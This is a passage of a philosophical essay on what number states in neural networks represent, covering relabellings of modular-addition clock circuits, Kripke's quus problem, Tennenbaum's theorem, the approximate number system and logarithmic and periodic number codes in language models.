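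The network that adds modulo 113 has 112 such readings. If we rename each residue a as 14 × a, the activations stay the same and all the sums are still correct, but the main frequencies change from 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 to 1, 54, 11, 3 and 36. (The hand at frequency 54 now turns backwards.) Nothing in the circles shows which set of names is right.

Structuralists face this difficulty within mathematics. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the complex numbers i and −i have exactly the same structural properties, so critics ask how a structuralist can count them as two numbers. The same question arises for the six non-zero residues modulo 7 if addition is the only operation. Some structuralists respond by adding a name for one of the positions, and others treat the difference between the positions as basic. The second response doesn't help with the network, because we can know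 that the six positions are distinct without knowing which state goes with which position.

In some structures, such as the natural numbers in their usual order, the only automorphism is the identity, which leaves everything in place. Only 0 has nothing below it, so 0 must stay where it is. Then 1 must stay because it is the smallest of the rest, and so on.

If we include multiplication, the only relabelling that preserves arithmetic modulo a prime p is also the one that leaves every number unchanged. A relabelling that preserves addition multiplies every number by some non-zero m, so it turns 1 × 1 = 1 into m × m = m, which is true only when m is 1. If a network used the same states for both operations, only one state could be 1.

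The small networks described so far learn only one operation, so they don't have this advantage. GPT-J may have more of it, because it uses its number states for several tasks. But when it adds, it makes little use of the straight-line part of the helix, which carries the numbers' order, so that order can do little to fix what the states represent during addition.

### Addition or multiplication?

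Structure can also leave the operation unsettled. Modulo 7, each number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3:

| Number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent of 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |

We can multiply two numbers by adding their exponents modulo 6. For 4 × 5, the exponents are 4 and 5, which add up to 9, or 3 modulo 6. The number with exponent 3 is 6, and 4 × 5 is 6 modulo 7. The exponent is called the *discrete logarithm*, and replacing each number with its exponent turns the multiplication table into an addition table.

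*The Discrete-Log Clock* applies this to a one-layer transformer that multiplies the numbers from 1 to 112 modulo 113. Earlier researchers had found that networks trained on such multiplication seemed to use every frequency, unlike networks trained on addition. This transformer's embeddings also seemed to use every frequency when the numbers were in their usual order, but four frequencies stood out when the numbers were ordered by their exponents. In the exponent order, 496 of the 512 neurons had more than 85% of their energy at a single frequency, compared with none in the usual order. The same mechanism appeared in about 80% of training runs with this modulus.

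So the transformer has a clock circuit for addition modulo 112. Renaming the tokens of a network that adds modulo 112 would turn it into one that multiplies modulo 113, without changing its circuit. What, then, makes the transformer's calculation multiplication rather than addition?

The natural answer is that the network multiplies by adding exponents, as a slide rule multiplies by adding lengths, but this assumes that the tokens stand for the numbers from 1 to 112. On that assumption, the embeddings convert the numbers into exponents, and the output weights convert the result back. Considered alone, the circles fit addition modulo 112 just as well. Cummins's demand for directness doesn't clearly decide between the two readings either, because multiplication is the simpler reading of the tokens and addition is the simpler reading of the circles.

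Choosing multiplication doesn't settle which number each state stands for either. Cubing every number modulo 113 preserves all the products, since the cube of a × b is the cube of a times the cube of b. There are 48 relabellings of this kind, including the identity.

### Can anything exclude the rival readings?

The most obvious remedy is to start from what the tokens represent. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* assumes that a system's inputs and outputs already have contents, then examines what the states between them represent. If the tokens "3", "5" and "1" stand for 3, 5 and 1, only one of the relabellings fits. This settles which number is meant, but the tokens' contents come from people's use of numerals.

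We could instead ask what the tokens mean in the network itself, as Cummins does with mislabelled buttons. That would reveal a swap of 3 and 6, which makes some of the sums false. But if someone multiplies every token by 3 modulo 7, "3 + 5 = 1" becomes "2 + 1 = 3", and all 49 sums likewise turn into sums from the same table. The complete table is unchanged, so there is no scrambled arrangement to correct.

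The states' causes might also help fix what they represent. Collins (2009), in *The Nature and Implementation of Representation in Biological Systems*, proposes that causal history determines what a representation refers to, while structure determines how it represents that thing. This may suit an animal that perceives its surroundings, but in the network the causal history leads back to a token rather than a number.

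Naturalness, a preference for contents that aren't contrived, excludes Nixon and quasi-addition. It doesn't exclude the automorphisms, because they keep the ordinary residues and the ordinary operation. Preferring simplicity can even favor the wrong readings. The simplest description of a circle is probably the one with frequency 1, but in the network that adds modulo 113, we can choose names that give any one of the five circles frequency 1. Simplicity therefore yields at least five competing readings, none of them the usual one.

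A further remedy is to restrict the mappings that researchers may use between a network and an algorithm. In *causal abstraction*, they match states of the network to variables in the algorithm and check that interventions on both have corresponding effects. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this test is trivial if the mappings can be as complicated as we like. Their theorem assumes that:

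- the possible inputs are countable
- no layer merges two different inputs
- every layer has states that could lead to each possible output
- the algorithm's steps can fit into the network in the right order
- the network solves the task

Under these assumptions, every algorithm for the task counts as an abstraction of the network. If the adding network met them, we could say that it looks up the answer in a table, that it combines rotations, or that it computes 8 and then subtracts 7.

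The experiments went further than the theorem, because they included networks that couldn't do the task. In one experiment, a language model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and has to supply "Juana". Sutter and colleagues matched a simple algorithm for this task to models with random weights. Interventions had the predicted effect on 100% of test examples, but the match did not hold when the test used names that hadn't been used to fit the mapping. Linear mappings came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they can't formally justify a preference for linear mappings.

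*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* compares the theorem to Putnam's 1988 argument that any physical system implements any finite automaton, a simple kind of computing machine. It accepts that an unrestricted mapping can show that a network implements an algorithm, but argues that this doesn't always explain much. We usually want to predict what a system will do with new inputs, and a contrived mapping does that poorly. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning* (2026) adds that matching effects alone don't show where in the network each variable is. To show that, researchers also need to assign each variable its own part of the network.

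These restrictions give us good reason to say that the network uses a clock algorithm rather than a table, but they don't help us choose among the 112 readings of the clock. The linear probe that detects a wave of frequency 14 under the usual names detects a wave of frequency 1 under the new names, with equal accuracy. The new names also give correct predictions for unseen sums and for interventions, provided we rename the inputs and outputs too.

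Cummins argues that success at the task doesn't settle which content is meant either. If a numerical function and a natural process have the same structure, a robot that simulates the function will pick up rubbish just as well as one that simulates the process. Similarly, we ordinarily say that the checker accepts "1" as the answer to "3 + 5" because 8 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7. If we multiply every content by 3 modulo 7, the tokens "3", "5" and "1" stand for 2, 1 and 3, and the checker accepts the answer because 2 + 1 is 3. Every answer that is correct on one reading is correct on the other, so the checker can separate the two readings only if its own tokens already stand for particular numbers.

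## Does a finite clock represent the natural numbers or only remainders?

The network that adds modulo 113 has a state for each number from 0 to 112, and adding 1 to 112 brings it back to 0. The natural numbers (0, 1, 2, 3 and so on) never come back to the start. Even if something settles which state goes with 5, so that the relabellings in the last section don't arise, that state could have at least three contents:

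- the natural number 5, which is a different number from 118
- the *residue class* of 5, which contains every number that leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 113, including 5, 118 and 231
- a bare position on a cycle, five places after the start, with no connection to counting or division

The return to 0 doesn't by itself exclude the natural number, because the network might add 60 and 60 to get 120, then find the remainder of 7 when 120 is divided by 113. But the clock circuit never computes the full total. It gives 60 + 60 the same position as 3 + 4, so the result doesn't indicate whether the total passed 113. If researchers added a token for 118 and placed it by the circuit's own formula, it would coincide with 5 on all five circles. The natural-number reading therefore relies on a distinction that the circuit can't make.

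Choosing between the residue class and the bare position is harder, because addition works exactly the same way for both. A residue class consists of ordinary whole numbers, so a state could hardly represent one without some connection to those numbers, and the circles don't supply that connection.

### Two children who learn to count

Psychologists have debated a similar puzzle about children. On a popular theory, children first learn what "one", "two" and "three" mean. They then notice that each word in the counting list refers to one more object than the word before, and extend the pattern to the rest of the list. Rips, Asmuth and Bloomfield (2006), in *Giving the boot to the bootstrap*, argue that this inference can't give a child the concept of the natural numbers.

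They imagine three-year-old twins, Fran and Jan, who can recite the words up to "nine" and know what the first three mean. Both twins conclude that each word in the list refers to collections with one more object than the word before it. Fran then learns ordinary counting, but a "diabolic parent" teaches Jan that "none" comes after "nine" and that the list then starts again. Jan says "none" when there are 10 cookies on a plate and "one" when there are 11 or 21.

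Jan always follows the rule that both twins inferred, moving to the next word whenever someone adds a cookie, but she has only ten numbers. Rips and colleagues attribute this to the phrase "the next word", which has no definite meaning beyond the words a child has memorised. They mention three constraints that would exclude loops, essentially Richard Dedekind's axioms of 1888, but a child who grasped these would already have the natural numbers and wouldn't need the inference.

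Margolis and Laurence (2008), in *How to learn the natural numbers*, reply that Rips and colleagues misdescribe the starting point. If Jan knows only that "two" refers to some property of collections with two objects, that property could be having 2, 12 or 22 objects. But on the theory they are discussing, children learn that "two" means exactly two before they understand counting. If each next word means exactly one more, "four" then means four, and the list doesn't loop. Margolis and Laurence accept that a child's behaviour also fits stranger meanings of the number words, but they say the same is true of "cat". A child's use of "cat" equally fits a meaning that includes Australian chickens, and this doesn't show that the word has no definite meaning.

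They suggest that the exact meanings come from an innate module, which they sketch as a small neural network with one output unit for each number from one to four. Any single object that the child is tracking switches on the unit for one. Any two objects switch on the unit for two, which switches off the unit for one. The units represent numbers because of what in the world reliably activates them. This reply doesn't work for the network that adds modulo 113, which receives only tokens.

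In a rejoinder, Rips, Asmuth and Bloomfield (2008), in *Do children learn the integers by induction?*, grant that "one", "two" and "three" have fixed, exact meanings and describe another loop. This time Jan's words up to "nine" have their normal meanings, but "ten" comes after both "nine" and "nineteen". "Ten" therefore means 10, 20, 30 and so on, while each word still refers to one more than the word before it. We can compare both loops with the three constraints:

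| Constraint | Natural numbers | Jan's first loop, or the residues modulo 113 | Loop from "nineteen" to "ten" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No number comes before the first | Yes | No | Yes |
| Different numbers have different successors | Yes | Yes | No |
| Repeated steps from the first number reach all the others | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Philosophers have imagined number systems that loop, and at least one child has believed that numbers really do. Rips and colleagues quote an interview with a six-year-old who thought that numbers go up to "million and ninety-nine" and then start again from zero.

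*Bootstrapping in a language of thought* (Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman, 2012) responds with a computer model of a child. The model receives sets of objects paired with number words and searches for a program that gives the right word for each set. It builds programs from simple operations, such as testing whether a set has exactly one member or removing a member, and it favors programs that are simple and fit the data. The candidates include looping systems, and the model learns one if the data support it, but from ordinary data it learns to count by removing one object at a time.

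This is a good answer to the objection that the theory must assume the natural numbers in advance. But the model relies on data about collections and on a particular set of basic operations, which determines what counts as simple. By the same reasoning, a learner that sees only sums modulo 113 should learn a loop, as the network does.

### Any finite record fits many functions

Saul Kripke raised a broader problem in a 1982 book on Wittgenstein. Sider's *Kripke on Wittgenstein* describes "quus", a function that gives the same results as "plus" when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. If someone has only ever added numbers below 57, all their answers fit both functions. Kripke asks what makes it true that they meant plus, so that they should now say that 68 + 57 is 125 and not 5.

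Saying that the person learned a procedure for adding doesn't settle the matter, because Kripke's sceptic can ask which procedure it was. Saying how the person would answer new sums doesn't settle it either. Guardo (2012), in *Rule-Following, Ideal Conditions and Finkish Dispositions*, summarises two of Kripke's reasons: our dispositions cover only a finite part of the addition function, and some of us are disposed to make mistakes.

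Rips and colleagues think Jan's problem is different from the one Kripke's sceptic raises. The sceptic compares two well-defined functions, but when the twins make their inference, neither knows any way to continue the list.

The finite clock avoids part of Kripke's problem. Addition modulo 113 consists of 12,769 sums, and researchers can check every one, so a rival function has no unseen sum on which to differ. If the network adds natural numbers, however, we have its answers for only a tiny part of the function. For example, GPT-J's answers to the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 fit addition modulo 200 as well as they fit ordinary addition, because no total exceeds 198.

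### Can the mechanism decide?

Researchers can examine a network's internal workings as well as its answers. To compute quus, a network would presumably need some part that reacts when a number reaches 57. If researchers find that one formula covers all the sums and that no part reacts to a threshold, they have good reason to expect that the network won't start answering 5.

*Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess, 2016) describes a 1984 lecture in which Kripke argued that even a machine's mechanism doesn't determine which function it computes. Every real machine has limited storage and eventually breaks down. Burgess defines "nultiplication" as a function that gives the product of two numbers when both are below some enormous limit and gives zero otherwise. No calculator will ever receive a number above the limit, so its answers don't determine whether it multiplies or nultiplies.

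We might say that the machine multiplies because it would always give the product if nothing went wrong, but whether something has gone wrong depends on what the machine is supposed to do. A machine that returns zero for a number above the limit is broken if it is a multiplier but working correctly if it is a nultiplier. The designers' intentions settle which of these a calculator is, but Kripke thinks that nothing physical would settle it for a machine that fell from the sky. *Kripke on functionalism and automata* disagrees, arguing that the standard account of what it is to compute a function survives this criticism without becoming circular.

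Nobody designed the clock circuit in a trained network, but training shaped it, and Shea would say that this can give it a task. Burgess gives such histories less weight and denies that natural selection gives a heart any purpose. Even on Shea's view, training on a finite set of problems can't easily settle whether the task is multiplication or nultiplication, since the two give the same answer to every problem in the set.

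I think the mechanism helps us choose between natural numbers and remainders. With more storage, a calculator could apply the same procedure to longer numbers, but more storage wouldn't change the clock's answer to 112 + 1. Kripke could object that "the same procedure" assumes we know which program the calculator is running. That is a problem for the claim that the calculator adds natural numbers. The claim that the clock adds remainders is more modest, because it requires us to set aside breakdowns but not limits on size.

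### Does computable addition single out the natural numbers?

Mathematicians also have difficulty specifying which structure they mean, because the usual axioms for the natural numbers, first-order Peano arithmetic, don't single out that structure. The axioms are also true of *nonstandard models*, which contain all the natural numbers plus extra elements that come after every one of them.

Halbach and Horsten (2005), in *Computational Structuralism*, propose that our ability to calculate singles out the natural numbers. They argue that things aren't numbers unless we can work out their sums and products. Stanley Tennenbaum proved in 1959 that the natural numbers are the only model of Peano arithmetic with computable addition, and the same holds for multiplication. No procedure can compute sums in a nonstandard model, however we label its elements with ordinary numerals. So if the axioms hold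 and we can compute addition, the model must be the natural numbers.

Tennenbaum's theorem applies only to structures that satisfy the Peano axioms. The Open Logic Project's *computable models* describes a weaker arithmetic, without mathematical induction, that has computable nonstandard models. One of them adds a single element that is its own successor. The residues modulo 113 also have computable addition and multiplication, since a finite table is enough for both. The theorem doesn't exclude them, because 112 + 1 gives 0, which breaks the Peano axiom that 0 is not the successor of any number. A network that computes sums on a clock therefore meets the computability requirement, but this doesn't help show that its states represent the natural numbers.

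A finite device also can't compute every sum. Horsten, in *Vom Zählen zu den Zahlen*, acknowledges that real computers have only finitely many numerals, so the argument depends on idealising what they do. Button and Smith, in *The Philosophical Significance of Tennenbaum's Theorem*, object to this idealisation. We can actually compute only fairly small sums. To cover the rest, we have to appeal to what we could compute in principle, which means in any finite number of steps. But someone who doubts that we have singled out the natural numbers will also doubt that we have a definite idea of "any finite number". Button and Smith add that this differs from Kripke's problem, because quus and addition give different answers to 68 + 57, while a nonstandard model agrees with ordinary arithmetic about every particular sum.

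Horsten replies that the proposal assumes that people refer to the natural numbers and tries to explain how they do so. It was never meant to refute a sceptic. Carrara, Plebani and Martino, in a chapter of Boccuni and Sereni's *Objectivity, Realism, and Proof*, think this explanation takes too much for granted, because we can't understand a procedure for adding numerals of any length unless we already understand what a finite string of signs is. They treat this understanding as a basic intuition.

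Horsten observes that procedures for adding use the internal structure of numerals. The numeral "905" consists of a 9, a 0 and a 5 in that order, and we can always write a longer numeral. This observation carries over to networks, though it would be strange to credit a circuit with 113 states with an intuition of finiteness. A network with a separate token for each number has no internal structure in its numerals to use, so its procedure gives it no way to go beyond its list of tokens.

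### How far does the helix reach?

GPT-J's helix has circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. On these circles, 3 is at 180°, 216°, 108° and 10.8°, and so is 103. The four circles first return to their starting points together after 100 steps, because 100 is the smallest number that 2, 5, 10 and 100 all divide. If GPT-J had only these circles, its states would form a loop like Jan's, but ten times as long. The model would have a different token for 103 but would treat it as 3.

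More circles would only make the loop longer. A circle with period 3, for example, would extend it to 300. Any finite set of whole-number periods has a common multiple, and the code repeats after that many numbers. Irrational periods could avoid exact repeats, but some numbers would still have codes so similar that a little noise would make them hard to tell apart.

The limit matters for ordinary sums because their answers go up to 198. The circles can distinguish all the inputs, from 0 to 99, which may be why the straight-line component contributed so little when Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the state for the first number. But they can't distinguish 130 from 30. For 60 + 70, the angles on the circle with period 100 are 216° and 252°, which add up to the angle for 30. To answer 130, the model needs the line or some other feature to supply the hundred. A rough estimate of the total is enough,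 since one that is off by up to 49 still distinguishes 130 from 30. When Llama answers 114 instead of 14, it seems to get only this estimate wrong.

If GPT-J uses the line or another feature to tell 30 from 130, its number states don't stand only for remainders after division by 100. Researchers could test the line by shifting a state along it by 100, without moving it on any circle, and checking whether the answer changes by 100. But a positive result would cover only a limited range and would leave open whether the model can continue past the numbers that have their own tokens.

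### What carrying would add

A car's odometer suggests how a device built from loops could keep counting. Each wheel returns to 0 after 9, just as Jan's words do, but its return moves the next wheel forward. The odometer therefore records each completed turn, and adding another wheel extends its range. The clock that adds modulo 113 doesn't record its completed turns.

Carrying does the same job in written addition. To add 478 and 356, we start on the right with 8 + 6 = 14, write 4 and carry 1. The next column gives 7 + 5 + 1 = 13, so we write 3 and carry 1 again. The last gives 4 + 3 + 1 = 8, so the answer is 834. Between columns, we need to remember only whether there is a carry. A machine with two internal states can therefore add two numbers of any length if it receives the digits column by column from the right, so having few states doesn't in itself restrict a device to small numbers.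 Burgess notes that Kripke's lecture covered this case and explained why machines with bounded storage can add but can't multiply.

In *From numerical concepts to concepts of number*, Rips, Bloomfield and Asmuth (2008) draw a related distinction between simple and advanced counting in children. A child who can do simple counting recites the number words up to some fixed word, while one who can do advanced counting can go from any numeral to the next, such as from 904 to 905, which requires knowing how the whole system of numerals works. A language model would give equivalent evidence by correctly computing sums with more digits than any in its training data, especially sums with long chains of carries. These are hard because models usually write the leftmost digit first, and that digit can depend on the last digits of the inputs. For example, 4,444 + 5,555 is 9,999, but 4,444 + 5,556 is 10,000.

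Correct answers to long sums would still be a finite record, so evidence about the mechanism would help here too. Wen and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B's states for the next digit also varied with the carry. If researchers could copy a carry from the third column into the eighth and get the predicted change, that would be evidence that the model applies one rule to every column instead of learning each column separately. The model would still fail on long enough sums. But if it still carried correctly and failed because it lost track of which digits line up, it would be more like a calculator that has run out of room for digits than like Jan.

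## Do these states represent numbers, or only magnitudes?

A language model needs only a rough estimate of size, in addition to its circles, to tell 130 from 30. But a state that carries a rough estimate might represent a *magnitude* rather than a number. A magnitude is an amount that can vary continuously, as length and weight do, so it has no next value. Psychologists and philosophers have the same dispute about the *approximate number system*, the imprecise, pre-verbal sense of quantity that humans and many animals have.

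### Weber's law and three experiments

The system follows *Weber's law*: how easily it distinguishes two quantities depends on their ratio, not their difference. Without counting, people can tell 8 dots from 10 more easily than 10 from 12, and they can tell 10 from 5 as easily as 10 from 20. A logarithmic scale with the same noise everywhere would produce this pattern, because it places equal ratios at equal distances. An evenly spaced scale would also produce it if the noise grew in proportion to the number.

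In *Large number discrimination in 6-month-old infants*, Xu and Spelke (2000) showed 16 infants displays of either 8 or 16 dots until they lost interest, then alternated between the two numbers. The first displays all had the same average total dot area and brightness, and the test displays all had the same dot size and density, so the infants could not use any of these to tell which number was new. They looked at the new number for 6.2 seconds on average and at the old one for 4.7. Another 16 infants, who saw 8 and 12 dots, looked at both numbers for about the same time. According to Hyde and Spelke (2010), discrimination improves with age, so that infants can distinguish numbers in a ratio of 2:3 at nine months and adults can distinguish numbers in a ratio of 7:8.

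In a second experiment, which Clarke and Beck describe in *The Number Sense Represents (Rational) Numbers*, Izard and colleagues played tones to newborns and then showed them groups of objects. How long the newborns looked depended on whether the number of objects matched the number of tones. Tones have no area and objects on a screen have no loudness, so it's hard to see what the newborns could have matched except number.

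The third used lines to connect items. Franconeri, Bemis and Alvarez (2009), in *Number estimation relies on a set of segmented objects*, showed adults two displays of squares for under half a second each and asked which had more. Lines joined some of the squares into pairs, and participants knew to ignore the lines. They still underestimated the joined squares, but a gap of a few pixels in the lines removed the effect. The gap hardly changes the display's area or density, but it changes the number of separate things. *Psychophysical evidence for the number sense* reports that joining 40% of the dots in a display made it look about 30% less numerous, though only 15% less in a dense display of 100 dots. Adriano and Vande Velde (2026), in *Perceptual grouping, not covert attention, drives the connectedness effect in the ANS*, attribute the effect to how people group the items, not to the lines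 attracting attention.

### What might the system represent?

Some psychologists, including Leibovich and Gebuis, think people in these experiments rely on a changing mixture of cues such as area and density. Clarke and Beck reply that nobody has specified a mixture that would explain all the results, and that the experiments with lines and tones are evidence against this view.

Tyler Burge accepts that the system tracks something more abstract, but thinks it represents *pure magnitudes*. The idea comes from the Greek mathematician Eudoxus, whose theory of ratios covered whole numbers and continuous quantities without distinguishing them. Rafael Núñez calls the system's contents "quantical" rather than numerical, a term that also covers perceived brightness and duration.

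Clarke and Beck think these proposals overlook that number, unlike weight, depends on what we count as an item. A pile of shoes, for example, has no number until we decide whether to count shoes or pairs. The experiments with lines suggest that the approximate number system is sensitive to what counts as an item, since joining two squares with a line makes people count them more like one. Clarke and Beck therefore hold that the system represents ordinary numbers, as properties of collections.

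They include fractions among these numbers. In one experiment, infants who preferred pink lollipops chose a lollipop drawn from a jar of 16 pink and 4 black over one drawn from a jar of 24 pink and 96 black. Ball objects in *Sizes, Ratios, Approximations* that this choice requires only ratios. We can add ½ and ¾, but it makes no sense to add the ratio 1:2 to the ratio 3:4, and the infants only had to compare the ratios in the two jars.

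Brown, in *Positing numerosities may be metaphysically extravagant; positing representation of numerosities is not*, suggests that the system may conflate number with other quantities, as children conflate weight with density. It could then track number when it compares dots with tones but partly track density in other situations.

### The argument from imprecision

The most common argument that these states don't represent numbers is that numbers are precise and the system isn't. Twenty-three is exactly one more than 22, but nobody can reliably tell 23 dots from 22 at a glance. Núñez holds that grasping eight requires treating it as categorically different from seven, not just usually different. Susan Carey adds that the system treats five and six as more alike than four and five, which hides that each number is one more than the last.

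Clarke and Beck reply that the conclusion doesn't follow. We can represent a person's weight roughly even though the weight itself is precise. The argument needs an extra premise, that representing something requires sensitivity to all its essential properties. But people can think about water without knowing that it is H₂O. A weaker premise would require sensitivity to at least one essential property, and the system meets that requirement because its estimates depend on what counts as one item. On this view, imprecision affects how the system represents numbers, not what it represents, just as analog and digital clocks both represent the time but in different ways.

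Ball doubts that a state's imprecision can be neatly separated from its content. If there are nine objects, a state that means "roughly eight" is right but one that means "eight" is wrong, so the two states differ in content. This seems correct, but it only modifies Clarke and Beck's conclusion, because "roughly eight objects" is still a claim about number.

### Logarithmic codes in language models

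Number states in language models also have a compressed scale. AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, gave six models numbers close to powers of ten and projected the activations onto the direction along which they varied most. The models scored between 0.54 and 1.33 on an index of spacing that is 10 for an even scale and 1 for a logarithmic one. A method that used the true values to choose the direction found less compression in every model. In Pythia-2.8B, random strings of letters, matched to the numbers in length, gave an index of 0.53, almost the same as the 0.54 for numbers, so the compression may partly reflect length.

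In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) compared the distances between states for 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000. In the best layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, these distances correlated at 0.93 to 0.96 with distances on a logarithmic scale, and at 0.51 to 0.69 with distances on a linear scale. The logarithmic scale also fit better in Mistral and Qwen models. Cacioli suggests this is because small numbers are far more common in text, so a system with limited capacity does best to give them more room.

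The models' behaviour matches this pattern less well. Llama needed a difference of about 20% to compare quantities such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight", which is within the human range, though the estimate is very uncertain. Mistral's accuracy depended more on the difference than on the ratio. Shifting Llama's states along the direction for magnitude affected its comparisons in an early layer. The same shift had almost no effect in a later layer where the logarithmic pattern was strongest, so, as with the circle of months, the model was not using the clearest shape.

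The noise doesn't match either. In animals, it grows with the number, but in *Same Geometry, Opposite Noise* (Cacioli, 2026), the states for larger numbers varied less from sentence to sentence, in all 48 combinations of model and layer. This may be because larger numbers are rarer, and rarer numbers occur in fewer kinds of sentence. But variation across five sentences is only a loose counterpart to noise in a brain.

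### How compression can coexist with lines and circles

A linear probe can recover numbers from a compressed code because any short stretch of a logarithmic curve is nearly straight, and because the probe has thousands of weights to adjust. With only 26 numbers, it can fit almost anything, and Cacioli's probe fitted perfectly at every layer. A probe can also predict the logarithm itself. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, did this in Mistral-7B with a typical error of 2.3% on uniform prompts and 19% on scientific papers. Even the smaller error would turn 580 into 567 or 593.

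Periodic features can supply the missing precision. Suppose a state consists of a number's natural logarithm and, at right angles to it, a circle with period 10 and a radius of 0.1:

| Pair | Distance on the logarithm | Distance on the circle | Total distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | 0.288 | 0.062 | 0.294 |
| 93 and 94 | 0.011 | 0.062 | 0.063 |

The circle makes 93 and 94 almost six times as far apart as they would be without it. But the logarithm puts 1 and 1,000 a distance of 6.9 apart, and the circle never contributes more than 0.2, so the overall pattern still looks logarithmic.

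Cacioli's results therefore don't exclude circles. Cacioli planned to test for periodic features only if the logarithmic fit was poor, so the test was not run. The choice of numbers would also have hidden circles. Apart from 15, every number above 9 was a multiple of 10, and a circle with period 10 puts all of those at the same point.

### Which arguments carry over?

Clarke and Beck's main positive argument doesn't apply to a model that reads numerals, because a numeral contains no items to join or separate. Matching tones with objects has no close counterpart in such a model either. A model that gives similar states to "570" and "5.7 × 10²" has learned two notations for the same number, and it can do that without being able to recognise a collection of 570 things.

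The worry about other cues does carry over, but here the cues are the frequency and length of numerals rather than area and density. Cacioli found that the number of digits explained much less of the pattern than the logarithm did. Nouns matched to the numbers for frequency showed no similar pattern.

The argument from imprecision applies to the logarithmic part of a state, but not to everything a model does. In Yuchi and colleagues' tests, models compared two numerals in the same notation without error. A clock circuit doesn't follow Weber's law, because 111 and 112 are as far apart on each of its circles as 1 and 2.

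### A model that counts characters

Language models do sometimes have to keep track of how many things there are. Text with a fixed line width is one example, because a model that continues it must predict where each line ends. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. In one prompt, the lines are at most 50 characters wide and the current line has 42. The word "tin" and the space before it would bring the line to 46, but "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model should start a new line first. It works this out in four steps:

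1. The embedding of each token contains information about the token's length.
2. Attention heads in the first two layers estimate the number of characters since the last line break. Roughly, they multiply the number of tokens by an average length of four and correct for long or short tokens.
3. Other heads compare this count with the line width. The count and the width each lie on a curve, and a head rotates one curve relative to the other so that the two states match best when the count is slightly below the width. Several heads with different offsets together indicate how many characters remain.
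4. The model combines the remaining space with the length of the word it expects next. These two quantities vary in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't.

Replacing the state for the count changed whether the model started a new line. Inserting "@@" also disrupted the prediction. In listings of changes to code, the count can restart at this mark, and the mark drew the counting heads' attention away from the line break.

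A linear probe predicts the count almost perfectly (R² = 0.985), although the states form a twisting curve in six dimensions. Ten features cover the curve. Each is active over a range of counts, and the ranges widen as the count grows. Gurnee and colleagues compare this to the way brains represent number. The third step is also the kind of case Mallory needed for the argument about attention, because a relation between two number states directly affects the output.

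The model seems to have a unit, since an eight-letter token adds about eight to the count rather than one. Its reliance on average lengths doesn't count against its representing number, since, as Clarke and Beck point out, vision represents depth even though it works depth out from indirect cues. But in fixed-width text, the number of characters is proportional to the length of the line, so all four steps would make as much sense if the states represented length. Researchers could distinguish number from length with text wrapped by its printed width in an ordinary font, where ten i's take up less room than ten m's.

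### What would favour exact number?

Ball notes that comparison, addition and subtraction work for continuous magnitudes as well as for numbers, so a system that performs only these operations might represent sizes without representing them as discrete. Sensitivity to whether two collections match one to one would be evidence that it represents cardinal numbers, and sensitivity to the *successor* relation, between each number and the next, would be evidence that it represents natural numbers.

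The clock's rotations are continuous. If we gave the seven-hour clock a hand halfway between 3 and 4 and added 5, the result would fall halfway between 1 and 2, and those two answers would tie. The discreteness comes from the tokens and the final scores. With all three frequencies, the scores distinguish exact equality from closeness, because an answer that is off by one scores no better than any other wrong answer. In a code for magnitude, near misses would score higher than other wrong answers.

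Language models have some features that make little sense for magnitudes. A length, for example, isn't odd or even until we choose a unit, but Hu and colleagues found that a version of Qwen trained on mathematics separates odd from even numbers along a direction almost perpendicular (88.8°) to the one for size.

Circles also make it easier to represent the successor relation. On a logarithmic scale, the step from 12 to 13 is more than seven times as long as the step from 93 to 94, so no single shift always adds one. On a circle with period 10, both steps are a turn of 36°. If researchers turned a state by one step on every circle and the model's answers rose by exactly one from any starting point, that would be good evidence that the model uses a successor relation.

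Exact equality is harder to establish, because a model can compare numerals by their digits. The open models that Yuchi and colleagues tested made no mistakes within one notation, but when asked whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger, they were right only 50% to 70% of the time. Probes identified the larger number in over 90% of cases, so the models' activations did contain that information. Extra training raised the models' average accuracy to 92%, and to 95% when it also rewarded states from which a probe could read the comparison. Before that training, the models may have been precise about numerals but not about the numbers they stand for.

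## Does the structure come from arithmetic or from text about numbers?

Language models learn about numbers almost entirely from text. People write 50 more often than 47, mention 1944 alongside 1945, and usually get their sums right. A model that learned these patterns could end up with number states that match arithmetic, even if those states tracked only patterns in the text.

Williams warns that a match with one structure may be a by-product of a match with another. For example, people use words for similar colours in similar ways, so a model's activations for colour words may match the colours only because they match the patterns of word use.

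### What counts as success?

Williams, like Shea, thinks the match that matters is the one that explains the system's success, and what counts as success depends on the task. Suppose Poland moved its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and hardly anyone had heard. A model that still answered "Warsaw" would be wrong if its task was to name the capital, but right if its task was to predict the next word, because most people would still be writing "Warsaw".

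Williams uses a model's training to decide between the two tasks. In *pre-training*, the feedback depends only on how well the model predicts the next token of existing text. The model isn't penalized for predicting a false continuation if that is how the text continues, so its task is prediction. Many models then go through *fine-tuning* with human feedback, in which people compare answers and a second network, trained on their preferences, supplies the feedback. People reject some answers because they are false, so Williams thinks these models also acquire the task of giving appropriate and true answers.

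Even if we know the task, we don't know which correspondence the model exploits. A model that only predicts text might represent the true capitals and then work out what a badly informed writer would say. Williams therefore proposes shifting a model's states to match either the real relations or the word statistics more closely, and seeing which change improves performance more. This requires cases where the two differ. For instance, "Australia" probably occurs with "Sydney" more often than with "Canberra".

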